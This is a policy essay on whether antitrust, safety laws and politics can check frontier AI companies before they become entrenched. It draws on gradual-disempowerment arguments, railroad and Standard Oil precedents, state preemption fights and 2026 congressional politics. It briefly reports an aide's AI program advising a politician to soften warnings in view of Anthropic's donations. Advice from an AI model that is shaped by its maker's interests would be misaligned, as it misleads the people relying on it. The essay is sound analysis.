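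5. Institutions that no longer need people's work or taxes will gradually stop investing in them and listening to them.
6. Politics will not repair the damage, because people who lose economic power also lose influence over the government.

For over a century, about 60 percent of American output has gone to pay for labour, so a collapse in wages would be a huge change. It would weaken boycotts, since people without wages buy less, and unions could no longer effectively threaten to strike. If the government replaced lost wages by sharing out the profits from AI, it would depend less on the people who relied on it for income.

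The evidence that governments neglect people whose taxes they don't need comes mainly from countries that depend on oil or minerals. Their governments can fund themselves without a productive population, and many have neglected schools and health care. Drago and Laine suggest watching the share of public revenue that comes from corporate taxes, which averaged 11.5 percent in 2022 across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Saudi Arabia got about 75 percent of its revenue from oil. A legislature that relied on a few AI companies for that much of its revenue would have a strong reason to protect them, even if nobody bribed or lobbied its members.

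However, the same countries show that resource money does not determine the outcome. Oman and Equatorial Guinea were both autocracies, and both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from their resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109. Drago and Laine report one explanation, that rulers who feared a revolt spent more on their people. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and its citizens shared in the wealth. The United States would also have long-established elections and courts when the change came.

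Drago and Laine answer that automated surveillance and drones would weaken the threat of revolt. They also point out that oil, unlike AI, runs out, which gives a government some reason to prepare its people for other work. They accept that a strong democracy could break the pattern but think few countries have one.

The argument seems weakest on voting. Most retired Americans do no paid work and so could not strike, yet politicians are afraid to cut their pensions because they vote in large numbers. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in a society that still needs workers, and that nobody has seen a democracy that doesn't. That is true, but it also makes the claim about what such a democracy would do a guess from rather distant cases.

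### How fast would it happen?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, dispute the speed of the change. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI with electricity and the internet. According to a course summary by Aalborg University, they expect AI's effects to unfold over decades and think existing institutions can keep people in control.

In his slides on the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes between inventing a method, developing it into products, and the spread of those products. A language model is an invention, and a code editor that uses it is a product. People then have to try the product and reorganize their work around it. A better model speeds up only the start of this process. According to the legal review site Jotwell's summary, nobody can hurry the later stages just by buying more chips. Narayanan and Kapoor also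 think early laws against catastrophic AI would probably aim at the wrong targets.

Drago and Laine agree with part of this, since they expect regulation, unions, cautious managers and slow progress in robotics to delay automation. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios, including Kulveit's, for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. The more important disagreement is about where automation stops. Both 2025 works draw on simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. In one, wages rise at first and then collapse before machines can do every task. In another, some tasks are never automated, and wages fall sharply but later recover. If the first is right, workers could have little reason to protest until they had lost most of their leverage.

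*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that a change can be slow and still differ in kind from earlier ones. The railroads suggest that a slow change can also outpace institutions. The railroads' effects took decades to spread, and institutions did adapt, but much more slowly than the companies grew. The short-haul rule alone took more than forty years.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* observes that some widely predicted harms, such as AI manipulation of elections, have not happened, while other harms, such as the effects of AI companions, surprised most people. This is a good reason to be wary of confident forecasts in either direction. But slow adoption mainly delays job losses. A developer can hire lobbyists, fund a super PAC or win a military contract before offices and factories reorganize.

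## Could today's laws and politics check AI companies in time?

If AI spreads slowly through the economy, legislators have more time to respond to the companies that build it. How much time they need is uncertain, because estimates of how long legislators took in the earlier cases vary widely depending on when one starts counting.

### How long did earlier checks take?

The table starts each case when the company became dominant or when its opponents first took organized action. The figures in brackets are the years since then.

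| Case | Starting point | First federal statute | Effective enforcement | Structural change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railroad rates | 1871, Illinois's first rate law | 1887 (16) | 1906 (35) | None across the industry |
| Standard Oil | 1872, the Cleveland purchases | 1890 (18) | 1911 (39) | 1911 (39) |
| Bell System | 1913, first federal antitrust suit | Already in force | 1968 (55) | 1984 (71) |
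| Corporate gifts to campaigns | 1896, Hanna's assessments | 1907 (11) | 1974 (78) | Not applicable |
| Google search | 2009, 80 percent of American searches | Already in force | 2025 (16) | None |

The dates for effective enforcement are partly a matter of judgement. The date for railroads is the year Congress let the Interstate Commerce Commission set maximum rates. The date for Bell is the year the FCC let customers attach other makers' equipment, and the date for campaign gifts is the year Congress created an agency to enforce the ban. The 2025 date for Google may prove too early because the company has appealed the order against it.

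The delays are shorter when counted from the lawsuit. Standard Oil's breakup came about five years after the federal suit of 1906, Bell's came nine years after the suit of 1974, and the Google search order came five years after the suit of 2020. Most of the longer delays came before the suits were filed. The Sherman Act already covers AI companies, so a government that wanted to sue one could expect to wait perhaps five to ten years for a court-ordered remedy. A check that needs a new statute could take much longer.

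Antitrust suits have not become faster, either. The Google search case is in its seventh year and still under appeal.

The table also leaves out companies that lost their position quickly, since they never became famous monopolies. Oil producers defeated the South Improvement Company in six weeks, and most of the combinations formed around 1900 lost market share as competitors entered. The long delays in the table therefore come from unusually durable companies, and a frontier AI company may or may not be that durable.

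### When is a check too late?

A check has to take effect before the company's position becomes irreversible, meaning that elections, lawsuits and new competitors no longer have a realistic chance of undoing it. A long delay doesn't necessarily mean the check came too late. Standard Oil's critics waited 39 years, and the Supreme Court could still separate the companies, though by then the government considered it too late to undo the Cleveland purchases.

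Nobody knows when, or whether, an AI company's position will become irreversible. If that happened in 2035, a five-year lawsuit would have to start by 2030 to finish in time. A campaign as long as the one to regulate railroad rates would have had to start in 2000, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

AI systems are improving much faster than lawsuits move. METR, a research organization, tracks the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. In January 2026, it reported that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Anthropic later estimated that it was doubling roughly every four months. Even at the slower pace, it would double 15 times during a five-year lawsuit. This extrapolation is shaky, though, because METR considers its measurements unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours.

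These figures measure what models can do, not how secure their makers' market positions are. Fast progress has so far helped rivals catch up with the leader. But it can also make a court's picture of the market out of date before the case ends, as chatbots did between the two Google search trials.

Forecasts of when more powerful AI will arrive differ by decades. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimate in July 2026 for the first general AI system was October 2032. The median answer in a Forecasting Research Institute survey of experts that spring was 2050, using a demanding definition and assuming that such AI arrives this century. A five-year lawsuit filed at the end of 2026 would finish at the end of 2031, almost four years after OpenAI's target, ten months before the Metaculus date and long before the experts' date.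 None of these dates is a forecast of entrenchment, which could come earlier, later or not at all.

### Which rules already bind AI companies?

Railroads had no federal regulator in 1870, but several authorities are watching AI companies in 2026. Most of these authorities are concerned with safety.

| Check | Does it bind? | Who enforces it? | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Yes | European Commission | Safety |
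| California's frontier AI law | Yes | State attorney general | Safety |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | State attorney general | Safety |
| Illinois's law on AI in employment | Yes | State human rights department | Discrimination |
| Antitrust law | Yes | Governments and injured companies | Corporate power |
| FTC inquiry | Only its demands for information | FTC | Safety |
| White House accord | No | Nobody | Safety |
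| Employees' open letters | No | Nobody | Safety and whistleblowing |

The EU has the strongest powers. It requires developers of the largest models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, examine a model, order a developer to withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can appeal, but the Commission does not have to win in court first, whereas the Interstate Commerce Commission did before 1906. However, the EU can delay its rules, as it did in July when it postponed its separate requirements for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028.

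California's law, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety plan, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect safety staff who disclose serious dangers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company with billions in revenue. New York's law will require incident reports within 72 hours and allow fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. The Illinois law bars employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against workers, so it affects developers mostly through their customers.

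A developer could obey all these safety laws and still become entrenched, because none of them limits market share, prices or political spending. But the laws may help indirectly, as the Bureau of Corporations' findings about Standard Oil's secret rates did.

The FTC could go further than the safety laws, since it enforces both consumer protection and antitrust law. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters in September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The inquiry concerns safety, and it will change what the companies may do only if it leads to a settlement or an order.

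The White House accord is weaker. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for each company. Trump called the accord morally binding, but no law requires the companies to keep it. AT&T's promises of 1913 also came in a letter, but AT&T wrote it to settle a federal antitrust suit, and there is no lawsuit behind the accord.

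Employees have had some success without any legal power. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking companies not to punish people who warn the public about AI risks. California gave some safety staff that protection about 16 months later. OpenAI's staff also stopped Greg Brockman's second gift to Leading the Future. Like the anthracite miners of 1902, these employees are hard to replace, but they would lose much of that advantage if AI took over their research.

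### Can Washington override the states?

The technology industry wants one national standard in place of different state laws. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, pointed to online safety laws that require a service to check users' ages while restricting the personal information it could use for this. His group counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It also estimates that overriding state laws with a national standard would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Almost all of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate relies on the group's own assumptions, according to *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

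Congress has so far not agreed to preempt state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. Trump then tried to act without Congress. His executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override a conflicting state law like Colorado's. The privacy group EPIC replied that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to do this, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

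The Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force cannot cancel a state law by itself. The Commerce Department must refer the law, the Justice Department must then sue, and a judge must block it, according to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*. The Commerce Department's list of objectionable laws was due by 11 March 2026, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

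Even so, two states changed course without a court ruling. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems, and the Justice Department joined the case. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the judge had decided whether to suspend it. In May the state replaced the law with a milder one that mainly requires companies to give notice. The lawsuit was probably not the only cause, since Colorado had already postponed the law once.

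Utah's bill would have required large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It cleared a House committee without dissent, but in February the White House wrote to a state senate leader that it was "an unfixable bill", and it died in the state Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) adds that its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, later beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5 to 30.5 percent. Minnesota and Wisconsin had similarly given up their railroad rate laws before the Supreme Court ruled on them.

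The dispute resembles *Wabash*, the 1886 decision that stopped states from regulating interstate rail rates before any federal law did. Trump ordered the task force to argue, among other things, that state AI laws violate the Commerce Clause, the part of the Constitution on which the Supreme Court based *Wabash*. This argument is harder to win now because in 2023 the Court upheld California's rules on how farmers raise pigs for pork sold there, although nearly all the farms were in other states. In Colorado the Justice Department instead argued that the state's AI law denied people equal protection, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026).

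The political situation is different too. Both chambers had already passed railroad bills when the Court decided *Wabash*, and a federal law followed within four months. If a court struck down state AI laws in 2027, Congress might need years to replace them, because Trump could veto the bill.

Congress could also preempt state laws itself. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a bipartisan House draft from June 2026 that would have done so for three years. Fiefia objected, "Three years is a lifetime in AI", and 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against a three-year freeze. The later FRONTIER Act, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, is narrower. It would stop states from adding obligations for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports.

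In November Trahan proposed turning this into a federal floor, which would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force. Obernolte had not accepted the change by the start of December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A floor would protect California's power to go further than Congress, but judges would still have to decide whether a state law that differs from the federal one is stricter.

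### What do voters and the new Congress want?

Public opinion gives legislators a reason to act. In an October 2026 survey, 66 percent of registered voters wanted more AI regulation, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* In NBC's exit poll for the November midterms, two thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reports that 65 percent of Democrats and 39 percent of Republicans called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote.

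The question combined AI with data centers, so the answers don't distinguish fear of the technology from anger about electricity bills. Voters in 43 cities also restricted data center construction, NDTV Profit reports. A company can satisfy such voters by paying for its own power, but that wouldn't make it less entrenched.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They will need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Trump has repeatedly rejected mandatory AI rules, and overriding a veto would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if everyone voted.

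The proposals mostly concern safety and local costs. Trahan wants independent experts to test leading models and developers to be liable for harm their systems cause. Other Democrats want to tax data centers or protect households from higher electricity prices. Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, wants an independent agency with power to police AI companies, which is the closest of these proposals to the regulator that railroads eventually faced. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) quotes the policy analyst Ed Mills, who thinks a law is much more likely than people expect. He argues that a crisis could change minds and that Congress could attach AI rules to a bill it has to pass. But two of the three speakers on a 1 December panel about state AI laws were doubtful. Fiefia had no confidence that a comprehensive law would pass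 within a year, and EPIC's director did not expect one either.

Congress can hold hearings without the president's signature. Democratic committee leaders asked five developers in October to report safety incidents within 48 hours, and from January they can use subpoenas. But they may have trouble focusing on developers. The latest promises described in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) concern the chip maker Nvidia and the return of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, after Trump pressed the board to reinstate him. A senator has proposed a select committee on AI (Associated Press, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, 2026), but some incoming House committee leaders oppose one in their own chamber because it would take over part of their work.

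Donations may also make Democrats more cautious. An aide to Hakeem Jeffries, the party's nominee for speaker, built an AI program that advised him in September to hold hearings "rather than a bill". It also suggested that he not repeat a former Anthropic researcher's warnings, given the company's donations to Democrats. *Democrats' AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026) reports that Jeffries's office denies he knew of the program or used its material. The aide built it largely with Anthropic's Claude, but that does not show that Claude was biased in Anthropic's favour, since any adviser who thought about donors might have given the same advice.

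### Why do AI companies ask for regulation?

OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September 2026, while its president was one of the largest donors to a network that wants light regulation. Anthropic supported California's law. Concern about safety is probably part of why the companies backed these rules, since many people at them feared advanced AI before they had anything to sell. But Theodore Vail also sincerely argued for a regulated telephone system, and regulators helped Bell keep competitors out.

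A company that wanted rules mainly as protection from smaller rivals should prefer rules those rivals can't afford to follow. The current laws mostly spare small companies. California's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the FRONTIER Act covers only models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. This could change as computing gets cheaper. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) warns that a fixed computing threshold will eventually cover smaller companies that may be unable to comply. He would rather regulate the leading companies as a whole than individual models.

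Large developers have more to gain from what they might get in exchange for accepting rules, such as preemption or protection from lawsuits. Under Ball's own plan, the government would license private bodies to certify developers that volunteer, and certified developers could not be sued for harm that customers cause by misusing their models. He thinks competing certifiers could adapt faster than a single government regulator. But developers could choose the most lenient certifier, much as the trusts chose New Jersey. Ball includes safeguards against this, but they would have to withstand pressure from very rich developers, who would be the certifiers' customers. Utah lawmakers face a similar problem with auditors whom the companies select and pay.

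OpenAI's position has also changed with the politics. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for an agency to license the most powerful models. Two years later, under a president who opposed such rules, he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. Whichever statement was sincere, legislators can require the tests and incident reports that the companies say they support, and still refuse to block state laws or limit liability in return.
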